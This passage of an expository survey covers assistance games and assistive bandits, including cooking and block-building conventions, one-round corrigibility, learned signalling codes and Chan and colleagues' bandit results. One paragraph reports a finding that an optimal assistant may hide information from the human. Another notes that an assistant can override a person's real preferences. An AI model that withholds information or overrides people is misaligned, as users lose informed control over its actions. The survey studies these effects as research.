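In the best solution, the robot begins with the meat, which both dishes need. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Someone cooking alone would never start by doing nothing, but here the robot can infer that the human wants a sandwich, because a person who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. The pause doesn't delay the sandwich, since the pair can prepare four portions in two rounds and the sandwich needs only three.

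In several versions of the game, pairs that reasoned like this always made the right dish. When the human acted as if alone and the robot only watched, the pair made the wrong dish up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. This table shows how often simulated pairs made the right dish in a task with three ingredients and four recipes. In each row, the robot's assumption about mistakes was correct.

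| Human | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects no teaching |
|---|---|---|
| teaches, makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| ignores the robot, makes no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| teaches, makes some mistakes | 97% | 75% |
| ignores the robot, makes some mistakes | 41% | 48% |

The human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's expectations. A human who made no mistakes could teach even a robot that expected no teaching. The robot's expectations made a large difference only when the human taught but made mistakes.

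Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 people to see whether people teach in this way. Each person played the cooking game with two robots, a "student" that expected teaching and an "observer" that did not. The robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but the student did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 people preferred the student, though they knew which robot was which, and the label may have influenced their opinions. Many reported behaving in much the same way with both robots. One said she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot she was working with. If that is common, a robot should expect some teaching even from people who have not been told to teach.

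### What eggs can mean

If the human's policy is fixed, the coordinator no longer chooses a rule for the human, only the robot's action, and the game becomes an assistance POMDP again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accordingly describe Fern and colleagues' model as a special case of theirs. The fixed policy can still take the robot into account. For example, it can be a teacher's policy, in which case the robot's best reply is to interpret each action as a lesson. In the full game, though, someone has to choose the human's policy.

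No coordinator does this in a real kitchen. Two of the rules in the kitchen table give eggs opposite meanings. Under the first, eggs mean pancakes because a cook making an omelette would have taken the cheese. Under the second, eggs mean an omelette because a cook making pancakes would have taken the flour. Either rule works perfectly if the cook and the robot both use it. But if the cook follows the first and the robot the second, the robot sees the cook take eggs and confidently brings cheese to someone making pancakes. A robot that expected no signals would have kept its belief at 0.3 and remained uncertain.

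Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem open. Their optimal pair of policies is the best that two parties could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned the goal. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, later analysed a mismatch in a related problem, where the human is still finding out which option is best. A human who uses choices purely as a code can help the robot perform optimally, but the result can be arbitrarily poor if the robot decodes them differently.

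Some conventions are more obvious than others. Most people would probably expect flour to mean pancakes and cheese to mean an omelette, which avoids using the ambiguous eggs as a signal. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that people tend to settle on such "focal points" when several conventions would work. A standard example is two people who have to meet but haven't agreed on a time, and who both choose noon. Focal points help when the same option stands out to both sides, but a robot's planner may have no reason to prefer the option that stands out to a person.

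The assistant can also send signals to the human. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that when each side sees only part of the world, even an optimal assistant may have to limit what the human sees. For example, it may hide incompatible versions from a list of software because it has no other way to point out the compatible ones. An assistant that hides information therefore does not necessarily have the wrong goals. Giving it a free and reliable way to tell the human what it knows removes this particular reason for hiding anything.

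### When one step settles the goal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* looks for games in which the human and the robot can reach a convention by a short chain of reasoning. Like QMDP, the method assumes that the robot will know the goal after one step. A human who tries to make the goal clear can sometimes make this assumption true.

In the example block-building task, two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one block, then the robot adds another. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

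Suppose the robot thinks the wide shape has probability 0.2 and expects a human who never makes mistakes but ignores the robot. Someone building the wide shape would always place a block at the side. Someone building the tall shape could start with either position, so the robot assumes they would choose the side half the time. After a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

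The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the human starts with the top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way, they build the tall shape. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below 1/3. The paper calls such a robot incorrigible in the short term, since no move by the human can correct its mistake.

Now let the human anticipate this robot's replies. Assume that the robot sometimes picks the worse reply, according to a Boltzmann formula with K = 1. The human's moves then have these values:

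| Human's block | If the goal is wide | If the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|
| at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the wide shape should place the block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape should now place it on top, because the robot can then be certain of the goal. A second robot that expects this reasoning can infer the goal from where the human places the block, whatever it believed before. It builds the right shape every time, as long as the human reliably picks the better move.

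The reasoning takes one round, in which the human responds to a simple robot and the final robot responds to that human. The paper proves that the result is the best possible for the whole game under two conditions. No action can be best for more than one goal, and signalling the goal must carry no penalty. A computer can check both conditions and find the convention in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

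The block task meets both conditions. The office-supplies example does not, because the human has only three actions for a range of θ values, and sending the signal loses 0.02 points when θ is 0.49. Tasks with more goals than human actions also fail, since some goals would have to share a signal.

Even when the conditions hold, the robot depends on the human to follow the convention. With the same starting belief of 0.2, and ignoring slips, the pairs build the right shape this often:

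| | Human ignores the robot | Human signals |
|---|---|---|
| robot expects no signals | 80% | 80% |
| robot expects signals | 60% | 100% |

The first robot always builds the tall shape, which the human wants 80% of the time. The second does worse with a human who ignores it, because half of the people who want the tall shape start at the side and get the wide one. In response to this kind of objection, the paper argues that a robot that expects signals still gives people more control over the outcome. That is true here, since anyone who knows the convention can get either shape. But the tests used only simulated players in this one task, so they don't show how many people would discover the convention. They also covered only a single move, so they don't show whether such a robot would keep accepting correction.

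### Learning a code over many rounds

A human and an assistant that start without a convention may be able to learn one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game with many short rounds. In each round, the human has a preference θ, which can change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward but never θ.

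The measure of success is assistance regret. Let h be a rule from preferences to human actions and a a rule from human actions to the assistant's responses. Over T rounds,

assistance regret = α · max over (h, a) Σₜ r(h, a; θₜ) − Σₜ r(hₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

The first sum is the reward that the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. The second is what the human and the assistant actually earned. With α = 1, they have to match the best pair's reward, and with a smaller α they have to earn only a share of it.

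Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning methods for both sides with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair would earn 0.9 points a round, the guarantee approaches 0.57 points a round.

No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which complexity theorists widely doubt. For example, a person might have three buttons that only send signals, and an assistant might have hundreds of playlists, each suited to some of the person's moods. The best code assigns the buttons to the three playlists that together suit the most moods. Choosing those playlists is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard.

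A simple method reaches at least 63% of the best coverage by repeatedly adding the playlist that suits the most moods not yet covered. With k buttons, each addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best coverage. After k additions, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best coverage, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. The 63% limit applies to the worst case. With three buttons and a short list of playlists, a computer could try every combination.

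The learning methods have to handle both sides adapting at once. The human's side computes a good pair of rules from past preferences and changes it only rarely. For each human action, the assistant separately learns which response earns the most, and it keeps checking in case the action's meaning has changed. The regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

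A code agreed in advance makes learning faster. Before the game, both sides receive the same random sequence of human actions. Whenever the human's side changes its rules, it plays this sequence as an alarm, then uses further actions to encode the assistant's new rule. With four human actions, 16 possible responses and a million rounds, the alarm takes 20 actions and the new rule eight. The regret now grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average loss.

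Both methods assume that the preferences do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If the preferences can change in whatever way hurts the pair most, the two may never learn to do as well as the best fixed pair. In one game with three preferences and two human actions, any pair of learning methods scores at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed pair, however long the game lasts.

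The method requires the human to follow an algorithm too. Two programs could do this, but a person is unlikely to press 20 buttons in a fixed order to signal a change of mind. The guarantees show what two cooperating learners can achieve, but people would have to learn in much simpler ways. Each preference also lasts for only one exchange, so the results do not yet cover longer tasks, such as cooking a meal, where the human pursues one goal over many steps.

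## The assistive multi-armed bandit: helping someone who is still learning what they like

So far we have assumed that the human knows what they want. But someone who has just bought four unfamiliar teas can't know which they like best until they have tried them, perhaps several times each. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how an assistant can help such a person. Its model is close to an assistance game, except that the human starts out knowing no more about the rewards than the assistant does.

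### The ordinary bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several arms, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. In each round, the player pulls one arm and sees the reward. Pulling the arm that has given the best rewards so far is a good way to earn reward now, but trying another might reveal a better one.

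In the tea example, each tea is an arm, and a cup earns 1 point if the human enjoys it and 0 if not. If the human enjoys the best tea 80% of the time and another tea 50% of the time, each cup of the other tea loses 0.3 points on average. Regret adds up these losses:

regret = Σ_k (μ* − μ_k) · (number of pulls of arm k)

Here μ_k is the average reward of arm k and μ* is the average reward of the best arm. A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round goes to zero as the game gets longer. This is a weak requirement, because the total regret can still grow without limit. With the best strategies, total regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it roughly doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. No strategy can do better than logarithmic growth on every bandit.

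### One party asks, the other pulls

In the assistive bandit, a human and an assistant play together. Each round has three steps:

1. The human requests an arm, based on the earlier pulls and rewards.
2. The assistant sees the request and pulls either that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the assistant pulled and receives the reward. The assistant does not see the reward.

The pair tries to keep its regret low. Chan and colleagues also define the inverse bandit, in which an observer only watches the human's choices and tries to infer the rewards.

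If the human follows a fixed strategy, the assistant again faces a POMDP, with the requests as its observations. The assistant can't see how good the arms are or the human's internal state, meaning what the human remembers and believes about them. The human's memory changes with every cup, whereas in a standard assistance POMDP the human has no memory and the hidden goal never changes.

That memory is difficult to track. Suppose the human remembers how often they enjoyed each tea, and the assistant has served the four teas 12, 12, 13 and 13 times. The assistant knows those numbers, but not how many cups of each tea the human enjoyed. That leaves 13 × 13 × 14 × 14 = 33,124 possible memories, and an exact belief needs a probability for each of them, in addition to the assistant's uncertainty about the teas.

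The assistive bandit is at least as hard as the ordinary one, because the assistant can never know more about the arms than a player who sees every reward. But an assistant that grants every request does exactly as well as the human would alone. Chan and colleagues asked when an assistant can do better than that.

### Helping someone who already knows

Suppose first that the human knows the teas well but sometimes asks for the wrong one by mistake. Each request is independent of the others, and the best tea is the likeliest request. The assistant can count the requests and always serve the tea with the highest count. It goes wrong only while another tea is level or ahead, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of requests. The losses therefore add up to a finite total, however long the game lasts:

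expected regret ≤ Σ_k (μ* − μ_k) / (√f* − √f_k)²

The sum runs over all arms except the best, f* is the probability that the human requests the best arm, and f_k is the probability that they request arm k. Suppose the human enjoys the best tea 80% of the time and each of the others 50%. If they request the best tea 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5%, the limit is about 1.4 points. If they request the best tea only 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, the limit rises to about 26 points but is still finite. A player who has to learn from rewards can't match this on every bandit, because there is always some reason to keep checking the other arms.

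### Helping someone who is learning

Each of a learner's requests depends on what the learner has tried so far, so the requests are not independent. Chan and colleagues consider a noisily greedy human, who most often requests the arm with the best average reward so far. Such a human may dismiss a good tea after one bad cup.

The assistant can prevent this by exploring every tea on a fixed schedule that becomes sparser over time. For example, it could serve the four teas in turn in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In all other rounds, it serves the tea that the human has requested most often. Exploration would take up 1% of the first 10,000 rounds, enough to serve each tea 25 times, and 0.1% of the first million, enough to serve each tea 250 times.

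Chan and colleagues prove that a pair using this kind of schedule is consistent. The schedule never stops, so the human's average for each tea approaches its true value, and the best tea eventually becomes the most frequent request. Exploration also becomes sparser over time, so the share of rounds spent on it goes to zero. The assistant makes up for the human's lack of exploration and filters out stray requests without seeing any rewards. However, the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and it could take more rounds than a person is willing to wait.

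### How copying can lock in a mistake

Without the exploration rounds, serving the most frequent request can fail completely. Suppose the human knows from long experience that a familiar tea is worth 0.5 points a cup, but has never tried a new tea that is worth 0.8.

Suppose the human asks for the new tea, the assistant serves it, and the cup disappoints, as happens 20% of the time. The new tea's average is now 0, so a greedy human asks for the familiar tea in the next round. Each tea then has one request, and the assistant serves the one requested most recently. In the third round the familiar tea takes the lead in requests, and every later request widens that lead. The human never tries the new tea again, and the pair loses 0.3 points a round forever.

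Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen to a greedy learner in a bandit with one known arm and one unknown arm. Once the human requests the known arm and the assistant pulls it in the same round, they repeat those choices in every later round, because the human learns nothing that would change their mind. This happens with positive probability when the unknown arm is better, so the pair is inconsistent.

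A perfectly greedy human could get stuck even without the assistant, but copying can make things worse for someone who sometimes asks for a tea at random. Suppose that after the bad first cup, 5% of the human's requests are still for the new tea. Without the assistant, the human would keep tasting it occasionally and eventually discover that it is better. The assistant treats those requests as mistakes and overrides them. Once the familiar tea leads by one request, the new tea has only about a 5% chance of ever catching up in requests.

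An assistant designed for someone who already knows what they like can therefore prevent a learner from finding out. The informed human's mistakes average out over time, but a learner's early mistake affects all their later requests.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

A human who learns badly can still be easy to help. Win-stay, lose-shift is an old, simple bandit strategy in which the human requests the same arm again if the last pull earned a point, and otherwise requests one of the other arms at random.

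Without the robot's help, this human never settles on one option. Suppose they enjoy one tea 80% of the time and the other three 40% of the time. In the long run, they drink the best tea in only half of the rounds, because they switch after every bad cup. They average 0.2 points a round less than if they always drank the best tea, so they are inconsistent.

An assistant that knows their strategy can help the same human play as well as anyone. The human requests the tea just served if it earned a point and another tea if it did not, so the assistant can work out every reward before choosing the next tea.

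In the following game, the assistant estimates the chance that the human will enjoy a tea as (cups enjoyed + 1) / (cups served + 2). This is the Bayesian average if every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The assistant serves the tea with the highest estimate, and if there is a tie, it follows the human's request.

| Round | Human requests | What the request reveals about the last cup | Assistant serves | Reward, seen only by the human |
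|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assam | – | Assam | 0 |
| 2 | mint | not enjoyed | mint | 1 |
| 3 | mint | enjoyed | mint | 1 |
| 4 | mint | enjoyed | mint | 0 |
| 5 | ginger | not enjoyed | mint | 1 |
| 6 | mint | enjoyed | mint | 1 |

In round 5, the human asks for ginger. The assistant treats this as a report on the last cup of mint rather than as evidence that ginger is good. The human has enjoyed two of three cups of mint, so the estimate for mint is 3/5, compared with 1/2 for the untried teas and 1/3 for Assam, and the assistant serves mint again. The human enjoys it and asks for mint in round 6, because they react to the tea they were given rather than the one they requested.

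The assistant in this game uses a simple rule, but it could use any other bandit strategy, including the best one. Chan and colleagues prove that when rewards are either 0 or 1, the pair can match the lowest regret that any player could achieve in the ordinary bandit. The human doesn't need to play sensibly. The assistant could just as easily help someone who always asked for the first tea after a bad cup and the second after a good one.

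The result depends on the rewards being simple. If the human rated each cup from 1 to 5, their choice to stay or shift would not reveal the rating.

### How much the requests must reveal

An assistant that sees no rewards can pull the right arm reliably only if the human's requests carry enough information about which arm is best. Suppose that in round t, the assistant pulls a wrong arm with probability at most f. With N arms, each equally likely to be the best, Chan and colleagues prove that

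information in the requests up to round t ≥ (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

measured in bits. This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors in guessing to missing information. To get a simple formula, Chan and colleagues round up two of its terms. Without the rounding, the requirement is

log₂ N − H(f) − f · log₂(N − 1)

where H(f) is the entropy of an event with probability f. With four arms, naming the best one takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the two versions give these minimums:

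| Chance of pulling a wrong arm | Simple formula | Without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 25% | 0.50 bits | 0.79 bits |
| 10% | 0.80 bits | 1.37 bits |
| 1% | 0.98 bits | 1.90 bits |

The human can't pass on what they have not yet learned. Chan and colleagues show that the human's requests must carry at least as much information about the arms and rewards the human has seen as they do about which arm is best. The assistant therefore has to let the human try every arm often enough. An assistant that always pulls whichever arm currently looks best cannot reach the logarithmic regret of the best bandit strategies.

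The bound also explains why better players can be harder to help. Many good strategies are partly random. If a player using one asks for mint, the assistant cannot tell whether they liked the last cup or picked mint at random.

### Training an assistant

To test the theory, Chan and colleagues simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. Every pull earned 0 or 1, and each arm's chance of earning 1 was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The simulated humans used five learning strategies:

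- ε-greedy: request the arm with the best average so far, but choose at random 10% of the time.
- Win-stay, lose-shift.
- Thompson sampling: request each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the rewards so far.
- UCL (upper credible limit): prefer arms that might plausibly be very good, with some randomness. Other researchers had developed this as a model of how people play bandits.
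- Gittins index: a strategy that is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

A sixth simulated human, called ε-optimal, knew the best arm from the start and requested it except when choosing at random.

Tracking the exact belief would have been too slow, so Chan and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next. In each round, the network received the arm it had last pulled and the human's new request, then chose an arm. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that gradually makes successful choices more likely. For each type of human, training consisted of 100 updates, each using 5,000 simulated games. The training program could use the rewards to improve the network because it had generated them, but the network never received them as input.

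When the robot had the right model of the human, assistance lowered the regret of all four strategies that were not already close to optimal. Win-stay, lose-shift had a regret of 3.5 with assistance, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy, the Gittins index. A player who knew the best arm would earn 40 points on average in 50 rounds, and one who chose at random would earn 25. The gap of 0.3 comes from imperfect training, since in theory the pair can match the best possible play. Imperfect training also explains why the Gittins player did slightly worse with help than without it.

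Chan and colleagues also tested inference alone, in the inverse bandit. They took five of a human's choices and calculated how much probability the resulting belief gave to the true values of the arms. They reported this on a logarithmic scale where zero means no better than knowing nothing:

| Human | Observer knows the human's strategy | Observer assumes the human is informed |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
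| win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

For three of the five learners, an observer that assumed the human already knew the best arm ended up with a worse belief than it had before seeing any choices, because it treated the learner's first experiments as settled preferences.

### When the assistant expects the wrong learner

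Chan and colleagues then paired each trained assistant with every type of human. The table shows how many points the assistant added over 50 rounds, compared with the human playing alone. Rows show the type of human the assistant expected, and columns show the type it was paired with.

| Expected human | ε-greedy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
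| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
| ε-optimal | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

An assistant trained for an informed human hurt every learner except UCL. Training the assistant for a learner was not enough, because the learner's strategy also mattered. Only an assistant trained for the ε-greedy human helped that human, and an assistant trained for the Gittins player made almost everyone worse off. The ε-greedy and Gittins strategies look similar from outside because both mostly request an arm that has done well, but they differ in when and why they try other arms.

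The assistant trained for the ε-greedy human was the safest choice. It helped all four learners that had room to improve. If those four were equally common, it would add about 1.3 points on average, while the assistant trained for win-stay, lose-shift would add 0.7 and the one trained for an informed human would reduce the score by 1.2. Chan and colleagues do not explain why the ε-greedy assistant works so well with other learners, and suggest looking for groups of learners that a single assistant can serve.

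For 12 strategies, including more and less random versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, they also measured how much the first five requests revealed about the best arm. The more a strategy revealed, the lower the pair's regret tended to be, with a correlation of −0.82. Less random versions of the same strategy were generally easier to help. The results agree with the theory, but several of the strategies are closely related, so they are not 12 independent tests.

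### Explore, observe, exploit

In two other versions of the game, the assistant doesn't intercept requests. In one, the human and the assistant take turns pulling arms, so the assistant has to act early on, when it knows little, and the human keeps acting later, when a random choice is a waste. In the other, the assistant moves first in every round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one. It sees the human's choice only when it lets the human pull.

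When the assistant moved first, the trained networks developed a clear pattern:

1. Explore: the assistant pulls the arms about equally often, so that the human learns how good they are.
2. Observe: it lets the human choose and watches which arm they prefer.
3. Exploit: it pulls that arm for the rest of the game.

The assistant learns nothing from the exploration at first, because it can't see the rewards. The exploration helps only later, when the human has learned something to reveal. An assistant trained with an informed human skipped the exploration, since that human had nothing to learn.

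In both versions, assistance lowered the regret of the ε-greedy, UCL and win-stay, lose-shift humans, and an assistant that ignored the human's learning was worse than no assistant in almost every case. But win-stay, lose-shift lost much of its advantage. When the assistant could overrule requests, the human could signal a bad cup without having to drink the tea they requested next. In these versions every request was also a pull, so signalling a bad cup meant drinking a random tea next.

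### What Chan thought of the paper in 2026

Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, reviewed it in 2026 and considered it a decent but not brilliant first paper. In Chan's view, the most important result is that an assistant that copies requests can stop a learner from learning. Using deep reinforcement learning to solve a complicated POMDP was arguably a second contribution, since this was new for this kind of problem when the project began in 2017. Chan was less impressed by the other theorems. The paper describes it as surprising that a worse player can make a better partner, but Chan found this fairly obvious, and thought the information bound served mainly to show technical competence.

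The main criticism was that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The project started with a general model in which a human learns their own reward function in a changing environment, and the early experiments included small grid worlds. After a conference rejected that version, the team narrowed the paper to bandits, partly because most of the experiments already used them. This made the theorems easier to prove but, according to Chan, removed most of what made the original idea interesting. A bandit has no state, so an action never changes which actions are available later or what they are worth.

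Chan also thought that a simple test with data from real people would have strengthened the paper more than some of its theorems and simulations did. Such a test might have shown how to use the idea in practice, which the paper doesn't address because it leaves everything to the neural network. Chan ran a conventional POMDP solver for hours to confirm that the networks' policies were optimal in some of the environments, and regretted not including more of those checks.

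### How people respond to suggestions

Two of Chan's co-authors, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, had already worked on a related experiment. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 52 people to play six slot machines for 30 pulls. Unlike in the assistive bandit, the program saw the rewards and suggested a machine, and the person always made the final choice.

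Each person played alone and with four programs. One used UCB, a standard strategy that adds a bonus to arms the player has rarely tried. Another, HA-UCB, gradually reduced that bonus to zero by the last pull. The other two pulled the arm with the best average, except that one chose at random 10% of the time and the other 90%.

| Player | Regret when playing alone |
|---|---|
| HA-UCB | 22 |
| UCB | 23 |
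| people | 23 |
| 10% random | 36 |
| 90% random | 40 |

Playing alone, HA-UCB did only 1 point better than UCB, but people had 6 points less regret with HA-UCB's suggestions than with UCB's. UCB did 13 points better alone than the program that chose randomly 10% of the time, yet people did about equally well with either. As in the simulations, skill at playing alone was a poor predictor of how well a pair would do.

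People first said which machine they wanted, then saw the program's suggestion, and switched to it only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game. But the suggestions influenced their later choices. People took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that HA-UCB would have suggested when they played without help, and fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. An assistant that predicts only the next choice would miss most of this effect.

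Pandya and colleagues also sorted people by how they explored, into 21 who tried every machine before settling on one or two and 31 who kept switching throughout. In the first group, 57% had their best game with HA-UCB, which also explores early and settles later. In the second group, only 16% did, while 39% had their best game with the program that acted randomly 10% of the time. The researchers sorted people by hand after looking at the data, so the idea that people do best with a partner like themselves needs a new test. But if real people differ this much, an assistant trained for a single type of learner is likely to fail some of them.

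### Learning from someone else's trial and error

Later work, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), goes further with the inverse bandit, in which the observer only watches. It shows that a learner can reveal more than an expert, because an expert who always pulls the best arm reveals nothing about how much worse the others are. If a learner gives up on one tea after three cups and on another after 30, the second was probably closer to the best. An observer who knows the learner's strategy can estimate the actual rewards from the pulls alone, provided the strategy is one of two common types.

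The learner's exploration limits how accurate the estimates can be. If the learner pulls an arm about n times, no observer can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n). Good learners pull bad arms only about as often as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so this limit shrinks very slowly, by less than a third between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. An observer would learn faster from someone who pulled bad arms more often. But some learners reveal almost nothing however much they explore. If a person always tries teas at random for a fixed number of rounds and then keeps the best one, the choices during the trial period give no information about the rewards, and the final choice shows only which tea did best.

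*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer without knowing the learner's strategy. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret goes to zero, it can identify the best action and nothing else. For example, a person who drinks mint tea every day may love mint and dislike all other teas, or may like all of them equally. The observer can still do nearly as well as the learner by copying the learner's previous action, which keeps its total regret at most 1 point above the learner's. Copying is harmless here because the observer's choices don't affect what the learner tries. In the assistive bandit they do, so copying could lock in a mistake.

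The observer can infer much more from a learner who becomes Boltzmann-rational over time, because how often the learner chooses each option then reflects how good that option is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe Chan and colleagues' work as the closest to their own, and leave open how much more an observer could learn by acting as well as watching.

Another approach is to recover what the learner currently believes, which may differ from the truth. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, do this for learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how good they think each arm is and how sure they are. The method works backwards from the probabilities to the difference between the learner's estimates. Suppose there are two arms and the learner is equally unsure about both. In one version of the model, small errors in the observer's measurement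 of the probabilities have these effects:

| Probability of choosing the favourite | Inferred difference between the arms |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 |
| 61% | 0.56 |
| 98% | 4.11 |
| 99% | 4.65 |

The differences are in units of the learner's uncertainty about each arm. An error of one percentage point changes the answer about ten times as much when the learner has nearly settled on a favourite as when they are still undecided. An assistant therefore has to learn early what someone thinks of their second choice, which is why Petriconi and colleagues use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

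Online recommendation is perhaps the most common real case of a program that helps people discover what they like. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a program that recommends one type of item at a time and observes only whether the user accepts it. In this model, the user rejects an item only when another has clearly been better in their experience, so a rejection is more informative than an acceptance, which may come from curiosity alone.

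The program first builds up the user's experience by repeating each type of item until the user rejects it. Once the user has accepted enough items to judge reliably, the program repeatedly offers the least-tried remaining type and drops any the user rejects, until one is left. To find the best type with a failure probability of at most δ, it needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ, compared with log(1/δ) for a program that could see the rewards. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes ten times as many rounds, rather than 1.5 times. Yao and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid this 1/δ scaling.

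In all these models, the user has fixed tastes and only needs to discover them. *Beyond expert users* (2026) draws on psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences during a conversation, partly from what the assistant tells them. Someone buying their first hiking boots may have no view on tread depth until they hear why it matters. The paper also warns that if designers test an assistant on simulated users who can answer everything, the best strategy is to ask them a large number of questions at the start.

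### People who avoid risk

Someone may also learn about the options accurately but be biased in evaluating them. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the assistive bandit to a human who follows cumulative prospect theory, a description of how people deal with risk. Such people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, give too much weight to small probabilities, and notice the difference between 1 and 2 more than the difference between 101 and 102.

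Suppose one arm always gives 4 points and another gives 10 points half the time, for an average of 5. If the human perceives each reward as its square root, as in Koller and colleagues' experiments, the sure 4 feels like 2, and a half chance of 10 feels like about 1.6. The human will choose the safe arm, and an assistant that learns only from their choices will learn to do the same.

To separate the rewards from the bias, the assistant needs more information than it gets in the original game. Koller and colleagues let it see the type of each outcome, such as "small prize" or "large prize", but not what the outcome is worth to the human. The assistant counts how often each arm produces each outcome. It looks for values that would explain the human's past choices, given the bias, and reverses the distortion to estimate the true values. It then pulls the arm with the highest average estimated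 value.

Koller and colleagues simulated 300 games of 300 rounds on each of two bandits, with two arms and three possible rewards:

| Average total reward | Risky arm better | Safe arm better |
|---|---|---|
| unbiased player | 100.4 | 155.9 |
| risk-averse human alone | 82.0 | 161.4 |
| risk-averse human with assistant | 84.1 | 159.2 |

When the risky arm was better, the assistant closed only about 12% of the gap between the human and the unbiased player, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, the human's caution was an advantage, and the assistant removed part of that advantage. The assistant also knew the exact form and strength of the bias, which nobody would know about a real person.

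The method assumes that risk aversion is a mistake. For someone choosing music, an occasional favourite may be worth a few dull songs. But someone who needs lunch every day may have good reason to prefer a reliable meal to a gamble that is better on average. The assistant could not tell from their choices alone whether it was correcting an error or overriding a preference.

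## Assistance compared with learning a reward first

Most of the assistants described so far learn what the human wants while they are helping. Machine learning researchers more often use reward learning, in which one program estimates a reward function from human feedback and another then optimises that estimate.

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. They aimed to explain why an existing model of assistance, which Shah credits to Fern's and Hadfield-Menell's groups, is attractive. Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, later explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL.

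Both approaches address the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand. Such a function specifies the right behaviour for every possible situation, and nobody can check them all. Shah points to many cases in which a program scored highly in an unexpected way without doing what its designer wanted. It is easier to ask people about particular situations and learn from their answers.

### Two modules or one policy

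A reward-learning system has two modules. The learning module interacts with the human and produces a guess about the reward function. This guess can be a probability distribution over several candidates. The control module then acts to maximise the expected reward under that guess. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a person demonstrates a whole task, usually by steering the robot, and the robot later does the task alone.

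A reward learner can therefore be uncertain too. It can plan cautiously, for instance by maximising its reward in a bad case instead of its average reward. It can also choose its own questions, which Shah calls active reward learning. But it stops learning once the control module takes over.

In assistance, a single policy does both jobs, and learning about the reward parameters θ is useful only because it leads to better help.

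### Reward learning as a restricted kind of assistance

Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance problem with two restrictions:

- The robot communicates first and acts afterwards, and it cannot ask anything once it has started to act.
- The human only provides information and does none of the work.

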